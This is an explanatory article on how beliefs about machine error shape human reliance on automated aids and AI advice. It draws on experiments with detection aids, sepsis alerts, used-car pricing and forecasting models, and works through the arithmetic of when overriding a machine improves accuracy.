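# How assumptions about machine error shape trust in algorithmic decisions and AI advice

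## What it means to assume a machine output is right or wrong

People act every day on machine outputs such as a smoke alarm, a sales forecast, a mark on a medical scan, an account balance, or a chatbot's answer. Checking an output takes time, and often the person who receives it cannot check it. Whether people check therefore depends on what they already believe about the machine. The assumption of error is this working belief about how likely an output is to be wrong, held before anyone has examined it. For example, when a navigation app directs drivers down an unfamiliar lane, those who expect it to fail once in ten trips are more likely to look at the road signs than those who expect it to fail once in a thousand.

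People's belief about how likely a machine is to be wrong works like a probability, though few would put a number on it, and it can be lower or higher than the machine's real error rate. Psychologists and engineers have studied both mistakes since at least the 1980s, first with automated decision aids and more recently with AI systems that recommend a decision to a person who makes the final choice. Two common terms in this research are automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output instead of checking it against other evidence, and algorithm aversion, a preference for a human judge over an algorithm that performs at least as well.

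### Trust and reliance

Trust is the attitude of expecting a machine to perform well, while reliance is the behaviour of acting on its output. Many studies have used the two words interchangeably. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) argue against this in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* because trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance. Time pressure, perceived risk and people's confidence in their own judgement affect what they do, whatever they think of the machine.

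People can recognize that an AI's advice is poor and still follow it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants rated one unhelpful assistant's reliability at 2.5 on a 7-point scale, but still followed its advice on 61% of the final trials, despite having received feedback along the way. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), an interview study with students, offers one explanation. The students trusted human experts more than AI but consulted them less because they feared looking incompetent. One student called AI terrible at mathematics, but a reason given for using it anyway was that nothing else is available at two in the morning.

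So people can assume that a system often makes errors and still rely on it heavily, and a researcher who only asks how far they trust it learns little about whether they use it well. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reach much the same conclusion in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments on AI advice. Twenty of the experiments collected ratings such as trust or confidence, but Raees and Papangelis judge that such ratings do not show whether people follow the right advice and reject the wrong advice.

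### Four outcomes, and why the acceptance rate hides them

Suppose a machine recommends one of two options, and a person either accepts the recommendation or overrides it by choosing the other option. Accepting a wrong output is over-reliance, and overriding a right one is under-reliance. Appropriate reliance means accepting right outputs and overriding wrong ones, so that the final decision is right in both cases. This requires the person to tell right outputs from wrong ones.

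The share of outputs that a person accepts does not show whether they accept the right ones. Schoeffer and colleagues give an example in which a machine makes ten recommendations, seven right and three wrong, and a person accepts seven of the ten. If the person accepts the seven right ones and overrides the three wrong ones, all ten final decisions are right. If the person instead overrides three right recommendations, only four final decisions are right. A person who cannot tell right from wrong recommendations, and accepts 70% of each, would average 58% accuracy.

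Researchers have nonetheless used such rates. Eight of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed report how often people agreed with the AI, and eight report how often people switched to its answer. Neither measure accounts for whether the AI was right. Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) note in *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* that there is also no accepted target to compare these rates with. One definition they list treats reliance as excessive when people accept the machine's answers more often than the machine is right. By that standard, a person who accepts everything from a machine that is right 99% of the time relies on it too much, although accepting everything would probably give most people the most accurate results.

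A person may also agree with an output by coincidence, because it matches what they would have said anyway. To account for this, researchers in about half of the reviewed studies had people answer alone first. They then counted only how often people with a wrong first answer switched to right advice, and how often people with a right first answer kept it despite wrong advice. This makes the studies somewhat less realistic, because in many workplaces nobody records an independent answer before the machine's output appears.

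Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, raise a more basic objection to the usual definition, which is that it confuses a person's prior belief about how often the AI is right with the choice whether to follow it in a given case. Suppose the AI has a 90% chance of being right on a question and the person a 60% chance, so following the AI is the better choice. If the AI's answer turns out to be wrong, the case counts as over-reliance under the usual definition, even though the person chose sensibly. Guo and colleagues would instead look at cases where the person and the AI disagree, and compare how often the person sides with the AI with how often an ideal decision-maker would, given the same information. Their point seems correct. The four outcomes are still the simplest way to count what happened, but a single case of over-reliance does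 not show that anyone reasoned badly.

### The break-even ratio

The four outcomes lead directly to a test of whether overriding helps. Let the machine be right with probability p. Let the person override a share c of its wrong outputs and a share d of its right ones. Every case then falls into one of four cells:

| | Person accepts | Person overrides |
|---|---|---|
| **Output right** | p × (1 − d): right decision | p × d: wrong decision |
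| **Output wrong** | (1 − p) × (1 − c): wrong decision | (1 − p) × c: right decision |

Adding the two cells that end in a right decision gives the final accuracy:

p × (1 − d) + (1 − p) × c = p + (1 − p) × c − p × d

A person who always accepted would score p. Overriding beats that only when the errors caught, (1 − p) × c, outnumber the right answers spoiled, p × d. Rearranged, the condition is:

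c / d > p / (1 − p)

The right-hand side is the break-even ratio, which is how many times more likely a person must be to override a wrong output than a right one before overriding improves accuracy. It depends only on the machine's accuracy, rising from 3 at 75% accuracy to 19 at 95% and 99 at 99%.

If a machine is 99% accurate, ten of every 1,000 outputs are wrong. If a reviewer corrects all ten but also overrides eleven of the 990 right outputs, the final decisions contain eleven errors, one more than if no one had reviewed them.

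Schoeffer and colleagues derive the same condition by counting (right overrides must outnumber wrong ones). They also show that if a machine is 90% accurate, anyone who accepts fewer than 80% of its outputs will do worse than the machine alone, however skilled they are. In their example with ten recommendations, a person with no ability to spot errors still has an 18% chance of beating the machine by luck, so a short trial may make a reviewer look useful when the reviewer adds nothing.

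### A worked case: used-car prices

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on judging used-car prices that provides every number in the formula. The researchers recruited 240 people in Germany and Austria who had some experience of buying or evaluating used cars but were not professional dealers or appraisers. Each participant looked at 16 real listings, with photographs, specifications and an asking price, and judged whether each car was reasonably priced or overpriced. A verdict from the language model GPT-5.1 appeared alongside each listing. Three independent automotive experts had determined the right answers, and the researchers chose listings so that the AI was right on 75% of trials.

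Participants overrode right advice on 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice on 9.7%, for a total of 30.5%. The AI was right on 75% of trials, so participants overrode about 28% of its right advice (20.8/75) and about 39% of its wrong advice (9.7/25). They were therefore about 1.4 times as likely to override wrong advice as right advice. When the AI is 75% accurate, that ratio must exceed 3 for overriding to improve accuracy. Participants' final accuracy was about 64%, below the 75% they would have scored by accepting the advice on every listing.

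Participants had some ability to spot errors, since they overrode wrong advice more often than right advice, but it was less than half of what was needed. Perhaps more surprisingly, their overall override rate was close to the AI's error rate. The AI erred on 25% of trials and they departed from its advice on 30.5%, which looks like a reasonable response. An override rate does not directly measure belief, so this does not prove that they had estimated the error rate well. But it shows that a roughly accurate assumption of error can still lead to worse decisions if the person acts on it without knowing which outputs are wrong.

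The experiment also shows how easily a display can shift the assumption. Some participants saw separate AI verdicts from the photographs and from the specifications, as well as the overall verdict. Agreement between the two separate verdicts carried no information, because the AI was right 75% of the time whether they agreed or not. Yet when participants could see the two agree, they accepted right advice more often (80.0% of the time, up from 70.8%) and overrode wrong advice less often (25.0%, down from 37.5%). Accuracy on these listings rose by 3.8 points, but c/d stayed at about 1.3, so participants had become no better at finding errors. They accepted more advice whether it was right or wrong, which improves accuracy only when the machine is the better judge.

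No group judged the cars without AI, so the experiment cannot show whether people did better with the advice than they would have alone. Participants also never learned whether they had been right, so they had no chance to adjust.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) found a similar but weaker pattern in a much larger body of data. It pooled ten datasets with over 41,000 two-option judgements, on tasks that included diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. The AI was right 77% of the time overall, but only about 62% of the time in the third or so of cases where people disagreed with it, because disagreement is itself a sign that the AI may be wrong. This lowers the break-even ratio for disagreements to about 1.6. In these cases, people kept their own answer 80% of the time when the AI was wrong and 66% of the time when it was right, a ratio of about 1.2. That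 is still below the break-even ratio, but by much less than the AI's overall accuracy of 77% would suggest.

Berger and colleagues give two reasons for such shortfalls: people are poor at telling right advice from wrong, and they tend to accept too little advice overall. Accepting too little matters most where the machine is much more accurate than people. In detecting fake hotel reviews, for example, people alone were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%, and accepting more of its advice overall would have helped. On other tasks, the main problem is telling right advice from wrong. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people answered law-school admission questions with AI help. The original researchers had suspected that explanations made people over-rely on the AI. People did accept somewhat too much advice, but this reduced their accuracy very little. Most of the loss came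 from accepting advice on the wrong questions.

### Unequal costs and more than two options

The ratio p/(1 − p) treats every mistake as equally bad, which real tasks rarely do. Let B be the benefit of catching a wrong output and L the loss from spoiling a right one. Overriding then pays when:

c / d > [p / (1 − p)] × (L / B)

Suppose software that clears prescriptions is right 99% of the time. Questioning a correct clearance means a needless phone call for the pharmacist, while missing a drug interaction may injure a patient. If the two mistakes were equally bad, a reviewer would be worth having only if they were more than 99 times as likely to question a wrong clearance as a right one. If a missed interaction is 50 times as bad, that break-even ratio drops to about 2, and even a fairly inaccurate reviewer is worth having. If a needless query is the worse mistake, the ratio rises above 99.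 Guo and colleagues therefore measure reliance by payoffs rather than by error counts alone.

The person making the decision may also be penalized for using AI. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) models a worker whose evaluator sees any use of AI and marks it down. Without this penalty, the worker does best to switch to the AI's answer whenever the AI is more likely to be right. The penalty makes it rational to ignore some advice that would have raised accuracy. If the AI is right 80% of the time and the penalty is equivalent to 10 points of accuracy, a worker who is 75% confident keeps their own answer. The worker could be estimating the AI's error rate accurately, even though an observer might attribute the choice to distrust.

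With more than two options, rejecting a wrong output no longer guarantees a right answer. If only a share r of the overrides of wrong outputs land on the right option, the condition becomes:

c / d > p / [(1 − p) × r]

When the machine is 75% accurate, a person who finds the right replacement half the time needs a ratio of 6, compared with 3 in a two-option task, because replacing one wrong answer with another does not improve accuracy.

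In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) count the wrong answers corrected and the right answers spoiled when AI systems check AI answers to 150 competition mathematics questions. They started with the most common answer among a model's 16 attempts at each question, which was right 78.4% of the time. They then had the same model write eight programs to solve each problem, and replaced the original answer when at least five programs agreed on a different one. Per 100 cases, this corrected 2.81 wrong answers and spoiled 0.67 right ones, a net gain of about two percentage points. At the same threshold, replacements from a second, less accurate model spoiled more answers than they corrected, although the difference was small enough to be chance.

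### Calibration

If the break-even ratio depends on how often a machine is right, it helps to have an accurate confidence figure from the machine. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy. If a system gives 100 answers, each with 80% confidence, and 80 are right, it is well calibrated at that level. If only 60 are right, it is overconfident, and a person who trusts the stated figure will expect 20 errors and get 40. The same test applies to people, including their assumptions about machine error. Someone who expects one output in twenty to be wrong when one in four is wrong has a badly calibrated belief.

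Good calibration does not guarantee that anyone can find the errors. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) treats calibration as separate from how well confidence scores distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A system that attaches 75% confidence to every answer and is right 75% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't show which answers to override. A second system attaches 95% confidence to half its answers and 55% to the other half, and is right at those rates, so its overall accuracy is also 75%. A person who would get 65% of the harder half right can answer those questions and leave the rest to the system, which raises their combined accuracy to 80%.

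Assumptions about machine error can be part of an institution's procedures, a law or an AI model's behavior, as well as one person's judgment. Managers at a hospital or a benefits agency make such an assumption for the whole institution when they decide how many of a system's outputs staff will review. Legislators and judges can write one into law, for example as a rebuttable presumption that a computer was working properly, which a court accepts until someone produces evidence against it. An AI model's behavior can also reflect one, through the confidence it assigns to its answers and how readily it changes them when another system gives a different answer.

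## Detection aids and alarms

A detection aid scans for one thing, such as smoke, a weapon in a suitcase or a patient who is getting worse, and indicates whether it is present. For decades, researchers have used such aids to study assumptions about machine error, partly because they can set an aid's error rate exactly, ask people what error rate they expect, and count how often people follow the aid.

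### Expectations before experience

Mary Dzindolet, a psychologist at Cameron University in Oklahoma, ran some of the best-known experiments of this kind around 2000. In the task described in *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), students viewed about 200 photographs of terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army base, for about three-quarters of a second each. About half the photographs contained a camouflaged soldier. The students had help from a "contrast detector", a program that supposedly scanned each photograph for contrasts suggesting a human figure and then displayed "present" or "absent".

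In one experiment, the researchers told half of the students that they would see the detector's verdicts and the other half that they would see the previous participant's answers, and warned both groups that the aid was not perfect. Before starting, students expected the detector to make about 14 errors in 200 photographs and the previous participant about 46. In a related experiment, the detector was right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the group. Those rates amount to 80, 50 and 20 errors in 200, all more than the 14 that students expected in the first experiment.

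Students did not always rely on the detector, despite their high expectations of it. In other experiments, they saw the detector's verdict only after giving their own answer. At the end, they chose whether their own answers or the detector's would count on ten randomly chosen photographs, with each correct answer earning them 50 cents in cafeteria coupons. Among students who had just learned that the detector was far more accurate than they were, 81% still chose their own answers.

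Distrust was part of the reason. In one of these experiments, 23% of participants wrote that they trusted the aid less than they trusted themselves. But about 17% of those with an automated aid, and 44% of those with a human one, felt a moral obligation to rely on themselves, which has nothing to do with errors. One student thought it fairer for the coupons to depend on the student's own performance. The 81% figure therefore probably overstates how many students believed the detector was worse than they were.

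Dzindolet and colleagues propose that people compare how often they expect a machine to be wrong with how often they expect to be wrong themselves. Someone who expects a detector to be wrong on 7% of photographs will ignore it if they expect to be wrong on only 5%. Since people tend to overestimate their own ability, they can reject a machine they think highly of. This explanation seems right, but it cannot fully explain the choices of students who had just seen the detector's error count and their own.

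The timing of the verdict also seems to matter. When students saw it before answering, they had an estimated 27% chance of answering wrongly if the detector was wrong and 13% if it was right. Over-reliance was the more common problem in this setting, and the pattern was the same whether the detector was 60%, 75% or 90% accurate. The two settings can be compared only indirectly, because one result is based on answers to individual photographs and the other on a single choice about payment. Students would also have missed some soldiers without any aid, so the detector did not cause all the errors in the 27% figure.

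### Explaining why an aid makes mistakes

Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues (2002), in *The Perceived Utility of Human and Automated Aids in a Visual Detection Task*, report three experiments with nearly 275 students. The students rated automated aids more highly than human ones, but when doing the task they were more prone to under-rely on the automated aids. To explain this mismatch, the researchers proposed that people have a "perfect automation" schema, in which they expect automation to work almost without error. On this account, people are less forgiving when a machine fails because they see a colleague's mistake as normal but a machine's mistake as a sign that it is broken.

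*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) describes three further studies that used the same task. Students initially considered the detector trustworthy. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable versions, unless the researchers had explained why it might err. The explanation increased both trust and reliance, even when they were unwarranted.

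An explanation of this kind doesn't indicate how often errors happen. A program that responds to contrast will mistake some shadows for people, whether it errs on one photograph in ten or four in ten. The explanation may have made each error look like an understandable slip instead of evidence of a general fault. It would improve students' decisions if it helped them recognize the photographs the detector was likely to get wrong.

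### Testing the perfect automation schema

If the perfect automation schema is a single belief, people who expect near-perfect performance should also be the least forgiving of errors. Merritt, Unnerstall and colleagues (2015) built a questionnaire to test this in *Measuring Individual Differences in the Perfect Automation Schema*. It has separate items for high expectations and for all-or-none thinking, the view that a system either works or is useless. In two studies, participants filled in the questionnaire, worked with imperfect aids and reported their trust.

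Scores for high expectations and all-or-none thinking were only weakly related. All-or-none thinking predicted how much trust people lost after the aid made errors, but high expectations did not. This is evidence against the idea that people lose trust because they expected too much. Merritt and colleagues concluded that all-or-none thinking alone may be the better measure of the schema.

In a study of the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which takes control of an F-16 that is about to hit the ground, pilots with higher expectations of automation trusted the system more, but all-or-none thinking was unrelated to trust. Two experiments with a simulated robot gave the same result. These findings are compatible with those of Merritt and colleagues, who looked at how far trust fell after errors, whereas the pilots reported how much they trusted a system. High expectations may raise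 initial trust, while all-or-none thinking may make it fall further after errors.

Gibson, Capiola and colleagues note that the questionnaire's items have shown poor internal consistency, meaning that people's answers to questions about the same belief did not agree well with one another. They wrote an updated version that is more consistent, but it predicted people's trust-related judgements only about as well as the original did.

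Rieger and colleagues (2023) challenge the schema more directly in *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema*. In their online experiment, people judged simulated medical X-rays with support from an AI, a human expert or a human novice. The three differed only in how the researchers described them. The support was perfect at first, then included errors, and then became perfect again. People trusted the expert most, then the AI, then the novice. Trust fell after the errors and rose once the support was perfect again, and people forgave the AI as readily as either human.

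The results on expectations can be reconciled if people expect more of a machine than of an ordinary person, but less than of an expert. Dzindolet's students compared the detector with the previous participant, presumably another student with no special skill at finding soldiers. That person resembles the novice in the X-ray experiment, whom people also trusted less than the AI. The results on forgiveness conflict, and it is hard to say why because the experiments are about 20 years apart and used different tasks. However, the claim that people are generally harsher on machines than on humans now looks doubtful for detection aids.

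### Why one machine warrants two assumptions

Experience gradually replaces people's initial expectations. Mayer, Rogers and Fisk (2009), in *Understanding Technology Acceptance*, report three studies on automated alerting systems. Small changes in a system's description altered how well people expected it to perform and how much they depended on it. The effect persisted through some successes and failures but faded as people kept using the system, and their behaviour came to depend on the alarms' errors instead.

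When the event is rare, however, the alarms a person sees give a very different impression of a system from its overall accuracy. Suppose that an alarm detects 95% of real events (its sensitivity) and also sounds in 5% of cases where nothing is wrong (its false-alarm rate). Suppose also that the base rate is 1%, so that 100 of every 10,000 cases involve a real event. The alarm then gives these results:

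| | Real event | No event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | 95 | 495 | 590 |
| **Silence** | 5 | 9,405 | 9,410 |

Of the 590 alarms, 495 are false, or about 84%. Of the 9,410 silences, all but five are right, which is more than 99.9%. There are many more false alarms than true ones because 5% of a very large group is more than 95% of a very small one. In general, if s is the sensitivity, f the false-alarm rate and b the base rate, the share of alarms that are true is:

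s × b / [s × b + f × (1 − b)]

The share of alarms that are false can change a great deal with the base rate, even if the machine stays the same. At a base rate of 10%, about 32% of the alarms would be false, and at 0.1%, about 98% would be. In an experiment where half of the cases are real events, as in the soldier photographs, only 5% would be false. An alarm can therefore seem far more trustworthy in a laboratory test with many real events than it will to the people who later use it.

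A person who uses this machine needs to assume an error rate of 84% for alarms and about 0.05% for silence. The machine's overall accuracy of 95% is a poor guide to either rate. The break-even ratio for overriding the machine is about 0.2 when it sounds an alarm and about 1,900 when it is silent.

An alarm that is usually false can still be worth answering. In this example, it raises the chance of a real event from 1% to 16%. People who answer every alarm respond to 5.2 false ones for each true one, so answering is worthwhile if the benefit of catching a real event is more than 5.2 times the burden of a needless response, as it easily is for a fire in an occupied building. Overall accuracy is a misleading measure here too, because a device that never sounded would be right 99% of the time.

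Designers can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold for sounding the alarm, but the alarm will then usually miss more real events. For half of the alarms in the example to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to just under 1% with no loss of sensitivity. The best threshold also depends on how people respond. Dzindolet and colleagues cite an analysis by Sorkin and Woods (1985), who found that the setting that works best for an aid alone does not always work best for a person and an aid together.

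### False alarms and misses

Joachim Meyer, a human-factors researcher, proposed in 2001 that responding to an alarm (compliance) and acting on the absence of one (reliance) are separate behaviours. This meaning of reliance is narrower than the usual one, which covers acting on any output. Mayer and colleagues illustrate the difference with a car that warns of vehicles in the driver's blind spot. A driver who starts to change lanes complies with the system by moving back after a warning, and relies on it by completing the lane change without looking when there is no warning.

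On Meyer's account, each kind of error should affect one behaviour. False alarms should make people less likely to respond to alarms, and misses should make them less likely to rely on the system when it is silent. An experiment by Sanchez (2006) fits this account well. People whose system produced only false alarms almost never responded to the alarms but almost always relied on the system when it was silent. People whose system produced only misses did the reverse. Both groups behaved sensibly, since a system that never misses an event is always right when it is silent. Older adults made the same adjustments, but more slowly and to a lesser degree.

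Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) found that responding to alarms and acting on silence were not fully separate behaviours. In their experiment, misses made people less willing to act on silence but did not affect their response to alarms, as Meyer had predicted. False alarms reduced both, and the researchers suggested that this was because they had lowered people's trust in the system as a whole. Systems prone to false alarms also hurt performance on the task the automation supported more than systems prone to misses did, and hurt performance on a simultaneous second task at least as much.

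One possible reason for the difference is that Sanchez gave participants examples of both kinds of error beforehand, which may have helped them tell the two apart. False alarms are also more noticeable because they interrupt people, while there is nothing to notice when an aid is correctly silent. The evidence is mixed. In a flight simulation by Johnson (2004), an aid was 80% reliable, and its errors were mostly false alarms, mostly misses or an equal number of each. People's overall dependence on the aid did not differ significantly between the three versions, but they performed worst with the one that gave mostly false alarms.

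Misses can also go unnoticed. In experiments by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), people flew a simulated aircraft while an automated system monitored for faults. When the system's reliability stayed constant, they tended to rely on it too much, whether it was right 87.5% or only 56.25% of the time. When its reliability switched between those two levels every ten minutes, they watched it more carefully and relied on it appropriately. The over-reliance appeared only when people also had two other tasks to do by hand. Without those tasks, they checked the system and caught its failures. People who are too busy to check a system can therefore continue to badly misjudge how often it misses faults.

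### Sepsis alerts in hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Early treatment can save lives, so many hospitals use software that alerts staff to patients at risk. One such system is the Epic Sepsis Model, from the US medical-records company Epic Systems. It gives each patient a risk score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score crosses a threshold. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version, and more than 100 healthcare organizations still used the first.

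Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the second version on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. For each system, they chose the threshold at which the model would flag 60% of sepsis cases. At those thresholds, 74% to 87% of the flags were false alarms. When the model did not flag a patient, it was right 97% to 99% of the time.

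These figures understate the workload because the model keeps rescoring the same patients. Wong and colleagues estimate that a hospital would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that begins within the next 12 hours. Suppressing repeat alerts for eight hours would greatly reduce the total but would not make the remaining alerts more accurate.

At these thresholds, the model had not flagged 40% of the patients who developed sepsis. The absence of an alert was still nearly always correct, because sepsis affected only about 2% to 6% of the patients in the analysis. At the University of Michigan, for example, about 4% of patients developed sepsis, compared with about 2% of those the model did not flag. Patients without an alert there had about half the average risk, which is useful information but not a reason to stop watching for sepsis.

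When a condition is rare, an alarm can be right almost every time it stays silent and still miss most cases. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) tested the first version of the model on 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments. The model caught 550 of 3,730 cases, or about 15%, counting only sepsis that began within six hours of an alert. When it gave no alert, it was right 97.7% of the time, but simply assuming that no patient would develop sepsis in that window would have been right 97.4% of the time.

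Staff leave most alerts of this kind unanswered. Mirugwe (2026), in *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's sepsis alerts in 2023. Published response rates for similar warning systems mostly fall between 6% and 45%. Doctors who do not acknowledge an alert are not necessarily ignoring the patient, since they may have already begun treatment.

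Doctors' own accounts support this point. *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees* (Hijjawi and Ssentongo, 2026) surveyed doctors in training at a Pennsylvania hospital with a different sepsis alert. Of the 80 who knew the alert, 62 found it unhelpful. Among those who criticized the hospital's sepsis tools, 75% complained of alerts for patients who did not have sepsis, and 69% complained of alerts for patients already being treated for it. An alert for a patient already in treatment gives the doctor no new information, though an accuracy study could count it as correct. Only 92 of the 673 trainees answered the survey, so it may over-represent those most annoyed by the alerts. But clinicians in *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (2026) also reported that sepsis alerts were rarely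 accurate or informative.

### What override rates leave out

Hospitals and researchers often treat a high override rate as a sign of alert fatigue, in which staff dismiss alerts because they receive too many irrelevant ones. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews of alerts for doctors. Only three of the reviews reported whether the overrides were appropriate. In one study they discuss, drug interaction alerts had the highest rate of inappropriate overrides but not the highest override rate overall, so a hospital that looked only at overall override rates could have tried to fix the wrong alerts.

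A doctor who overrides an alert may not disagree with it. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025), doctors overrode an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease 742 times out of 1,243, or about 60%. In 650 of those cases, they selected a reason such as repeating the measurement, reviewing the patient's chart or talking to the patient. Most of the overrides therefore postponed a decision so that the doctor could check first.

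Clinicians also base some overrides on other evidence about the patient. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) examines 2,361 alerts about patients whose genes slow their breakdown of certain common painkillers. Clinicians overrode 37% of the alerts overall. They overrode 60% when the patient had taken a painkiller of this type before, but only about 4% when the patient had not. Habit alone doesn't easily explain this difference. The overrides may not have been right, however, since a drug that a patient has tolerated before may still harm them later.

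Habit seems to better explain why clinicians override some other alerts. Override rates for medication alerts can exceed 90%, and *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) warns that repeated false alarms can make dismissal automatic, so that clinicians also miss the alerts that matter. As in Dixon and colleagues' experiment, the false alarms affect how people treat the whole system.

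Even so, alerts with many false alarms may do more good than harm. *Sepsis alert systems in EDs tied to improved outcomes*, from AONL, a US association of nurse leaders, describes a meta-analysis of 22 studies with 19,580 patients. Emergency departments' use of sepsis alerts was associated with a 19% reduction in deaths. The analysis combined different alert systems, so it does not show that the Epic model has this effect, and Wong and colleagues did not design their study to test whether the model reduces deaths. But the meta-analysis is a reason not to judge alerts by the share that are false. If 13% of flags are correct, staff check about seven patients without sepsis for each one with it, which may be worthwhile for earlier treatment of a deadly condition.

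### Whether trust recovers after failures

The second version of Epic's model outperformed the first at all four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied. Staff who had learned to dismiss the earlier alerts would benefit from the improvement only if they started paying attention to alerts again, and experiments have had mixed results on whether people do so.

Trust recovered in several experiments. In two driving-simulator experiments, people's trust in a highly automated car grew while it drove without problems, dropped after a malfunction and returned during further error-free driving. Trust did not drop among drivers who had been told beforehand why malfunctions might occur and how the car would handle them. As in Dzindolet's work on explanations, the information protected trust without making the machine more reliable. Participants in the X-ray experiment by Rieger and colleagues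 also regained trust once the errors stopped.

In another experiment, an automated aid improved from 50% to 100% reliability over 300 trials, but people's trust in it kept falling, even after it had stopped making errors. The researchers had not told participants how well the aid was performing. They suggest that people learned from the early errors to ignore its advice, then stopped checking it and so never saw the aid improve.

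These experiments differ in several ways, so it is hard to identify the cause. The drivers began with a car that worked and then saw an isolated malfunction, while the people with the improving aid began with one that was wrong half the time. The drivers could also see that the car was driving well again. Visible success probably matters, because someone who ignores a machine's output and receives no feedback has no evidence that could change their mind.

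Behaviour may also change less than trust does. In experiments by Lee and Moray in the early 1990s, participants ran a simulated orange-juice pasteurization plant for two hours a day over three days. They could operate each part by hand or automatically, and one part failed from time to time. Trust recovered when the plant ran without faults for long enough, but participants rarely switched between manual and automatic control within a session, even just after a failure. A hospital that surveyed its staff's trust in an alert could therefore find that trust had risen even though staff responded to the alert as before.

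Telling people how well an aid performs can help where experience does not. Dzindolet and colleagues report that students made better use of a superior contrast detector when they received feedback on its performance after each photograph, at the end of the task, or both. They also cite experiments by Bliss and colleagues (1995), in which telling people how trustworthy an alarm was reduced the "cry wolf" effect, the tendency to ignore alarms after too many false ones. Hospitals that replace a poor alert with a better one may likewise need to show staff how often the new alerts are right, because staff who dismiss them without checking are unlikely to find out for themselves.

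## Forecasting experiments in which people saw a model make mistakes

Anyone who watches a forecaster for long enough will see mistakes, whether the forecaster is a person or a statistical model, because outcomes depend partly on things that nobody knows in advance. Models usually make smaller mistakes. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) cite a review of 136 studies on predicting human health and behaviour, in which algorithms did 10% better than people on average. They use "algorithm" to mean any evidence-based forecasting formula or rule, however simple. People still often choose the human forecaster, a tendency the paper named algorithm aversion. The researchers suspected that seeing a model err was part of the reason.

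### Choosing between a model and oneself

In the first of five studies, 361 people in a university laboratory played the part of MBA admissions officers. They read about real past applicants, including their test scores, work experience and interview quality, and predicted each one's success as a percentile. A prediction of 80 meant that the applicant had done better than 80% of the class. The measure of success combined grades, the respect of fellow students, the employer's prestige, and later promotions and raises. Participants were told that "thoughtful analysts" had built a statistical model using the same types of information from the records of hundreds of earlier students.

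One group then made 15 practice forecasts and learned the true result after each one. A second group saw 15 of the model's forecasts with the true results, and a third made their own forecasts and saw the model's alongside them. A control group skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for all of the next ten applicants. Each forecast that counted would earn a dollar if it was within 5 percentiles of the truth.

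The model made better forecasts than the participants did. Among participants who saw both sets of practice forecasts, the model's were off by about 23 percentiles on average and the participants' own by about 27. On the ten paid forecasts, the model would have earned people $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own forecasts.

Most people who had not seen the model's forecasts bet on the model, while most of those who had seen them bet on themselves. The paper's test statistics imply that the share betting on the model was about 40 percentage points lower among people who had seen both the model's forecasts and their own than among those who had not seen the model's. Seeing their own mistakes did not make people significantly less likely to bet on themselves.

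In another study, 354 people chose between the model and an earlier participant. Seeing both make forecasts still lowered the share who chose the model by a little over 20 percentage points, so attachment to one's own judgement cannot fully explain the drop. People were, however, more willing to choose the model over someone else than over themselves. In two other studies, about 1,450 online participants predicted how US states ranked by number of departing airline passengers. The model's predictions were off by about four ranks and people's by more than eight. Seeing both make forecasts lowered the share who chose the model by only about 13 to 16 points, perhaps because the model's advantage was so much larger, though the task and the participants also differed.

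Across all five studies, 83% of the people who saw both forecasters saw the model do better. Even these people were less likely to choose the model than people who had never seen it perform, though in the smaller airline study this difference could have been due to chance.

### More accurate beliefs, worse choices

Participants in the MBA study also estimated how often each forecaster would come within 5 percentiles of the truth. The last row of the table shows how often each one did, based on the average earnings.

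| Group | Seen before choosing | Estimate for the model | Estimate for themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Control** | Nothing | 47% | 37% |
| **Human** | Own forecasts and results | 48% | 27% |
| **Model** | Model's forecasts and results | 28% | 33% |
| **Model and human** | Both | 37% | 32% |
| **Actual rate** | | 18% | 14% |

People who had not seen the model perform greatly overestimated its accuracy. Those who had seen it estimated its error more accurately, but were more likely to choose their own forecasts over the model's better ones. Seeing the model perform had lowered their estimate of its accuracy much more than their estimate of their own.

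It is understandable that people who saw only the model chose themselves. They knew how badly the model did on a hard task but had no feedback on their own forecasts, so they could reasonably expect to do a little better. The choices of people who had seen both are harder to explain. On average they put the model ahead, 37% to 32%, but still mostly chose themselves. So did people who reported equal confidence in the model and themselves. If people compare the machine's expected errors with their own, as Dzindolet proposed, this last group should have split evenly or slightly preferred the model.

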